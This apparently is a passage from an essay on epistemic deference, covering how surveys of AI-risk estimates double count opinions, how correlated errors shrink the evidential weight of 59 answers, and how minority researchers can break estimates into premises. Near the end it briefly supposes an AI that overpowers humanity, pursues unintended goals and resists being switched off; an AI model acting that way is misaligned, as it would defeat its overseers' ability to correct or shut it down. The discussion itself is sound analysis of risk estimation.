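An independent impression is what a person would believe before counting other people's opinions. An all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account. Lewis makes this distinction between his credence (degree of belief) "by my lights" and his credence "all things considered". The two can differ widely. A researcher might give a claim a 10% probability based on the arguments alone, but 20% overall because many people she respects give higher estimates.

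Problems arise when people report one and others take it for the other. Lewis returns to Adam and Beatrice. Beatrice's impression is 40%, but she averages it with Adam's 80% and reports 60%. Charlie's impression is also 40%, and he wants to average all three. He should get

(80% + 40% + 40%) / 3 = 53%,

but he has only heard Beatrice's revised figure, so he gets

(80% + 60% + 40%) / 3 = 60%.

He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time.

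A survey can compound this error. Suppose one famous researcher puts the risk at 60% and nine colleagues have independent impressions of 10%. If each colleague averages the two and reports 35%, the survey's median will be 35% instead of 10%. A newcomer who then moves towards 35% gives the famous researcher's reasons far more than a tenth of the weight. If she reports her new figure in the next survey, the field will look even more united.

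The Summit survey asked for "the probability" without specifying which kind of belief respondents should report, so the answers may mix different kinds. McLean partly avoided this by asking his interviewees not to defer to other people.

Deference can also make a group slower to reach the truth. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person's guess is a weighted average of the crowd's average so far and their own observation. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. If everyone after the first person gives the crowd's average half the weight, the average of 100 guesses is about as accurate as that of 42 independent ones. If they give it 90% of the weight, the average of 100 guesses is only about as accurate as that of two independent ones.

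### How much 59 opinions are worth

People may make the same mistakes without copying each other's numbers, because they had the same teachers or read the same books. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation who had trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who had trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. A student who follows a good teacher may well be right, but the student's agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

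A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people's estimates are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another. If the variance of one person's error is *σ*², the variance of the error in their average is

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

With *m* independent people, it would be *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

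*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For the 59 Summit attendees and a correlation of 0.3, this is 59 / 18.4, or about 3.2. Adding attendees would barely raise the figure, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 3.3 here. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors in p(doom) without knowing the right answer. But people who read and discuss the same arguments probably share many of their errors.

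All 59 answers count as evidence of what attendees think, and they are equivalent to about three only when used as evidence about the risk itself.

How far the researcher should revise her estimate depends on whether her errors are independent of the other attendees'. If they are, her 15% should count for about a quarter of her final estimate rather than a sixtieth, which would give her 29% instead of 34%. But if she learned about AI risk from the same people and books as the other attendees, her errors are probably correlated with theirs, as theirs are with one another, and her 15% should count for only a sixtieth, like any other attendee's estimate.

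### Agreement without conviction

Some opinions people express aren't quite their own. Hyvärinen had a master's degree in computer science and worked in AI, but for years she avoided forming a view on AI risk. She told her local effective altruism group that she didn't know enough, and later decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway. Both excuses let her stay in a movement she liked without having to disagree with it.

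Her uncertainty still influenced other people. Although she had not formed an opinion on AI risk, one friend told her that he now took it less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important.

Hyvärinen eventually took a course on AI safety. After the meetings she felt relieved that the others hadn't "noticed anything". She realised she had been taking part as a version of herself she called "me but AI safety compatible". This version used the right jargon and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. The discussions changed that version's opinions but not her own. If she had answered a survey during the course, it might have recorded a conviction she didn't have.

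She was afraid of both possible conclusions. If AI risk was important, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, the movement had made a huge mistake, and she might have to leave it. When she finally asked her friends whether they would accept her if she was undecided, they said they would, and that many people had fuzzy opinions.

This is one person's recollection, and most of the people she describes were members of a local group rather than professional safety researchers. But it supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that modesty appeals to people partly because of self-doubt and concern about status. Someone who moves towards the group to avoid seeming ignorant hasn't learned anything from the group's judgement. That person's agreement may also mislead anyone who mistakes it for an independent opinion.

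### What someone in the minority can do

A researcher with an unusual view can keep both an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief. Lewis recommends relying on the all-things-considered belief but telling other people the independent impression, which helps them combine opinions without double counting. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks he should follow the consensus if he were made dictator. Christensen adds that a field may learn faster when its members defend a variety of answers.

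She can also look for the premise on which she and her colleagues differ. Suppose she and a colleague break their estimates into three steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Premise | Her estimate | Her colleague's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could overpower humanity will exist this century | 80% | 80% |
| It will have goals that nobody intended | 50% | 50% |
| People will fail to stop it | 25% | 75% |
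| All three | 10% | 30% |

They agree about everything except whether people could stop such an AI. Field's survey found that this was also one of the largest differences between safety researchers and academics. The two can now discuss how an AI might resist being switched off, which is more likely to be productive than arguing about whether 10% or 30% is right.

Breaking the estimate down can also show whose opinion to seek. Lewis gives the example of astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it would need, but weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce it. To judge whether people could contain a hostile AI, the researcher might do better to ask a few computer security specialists than to rely on the median p(doom) of a thousand people who have never worked on the problem.

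If she thinks she has an argument that her colleagues have missed, she can show it to them. Lewis suggests that a person with an unusual view could bet with a sceptic on whether the argument for it will persuade a particular expert. The expert charges a fee to read the argument, which the sceptic pays if the expert's opinion moves significantly towards the unusual view, and the person who holds that view pays if it doesn't.
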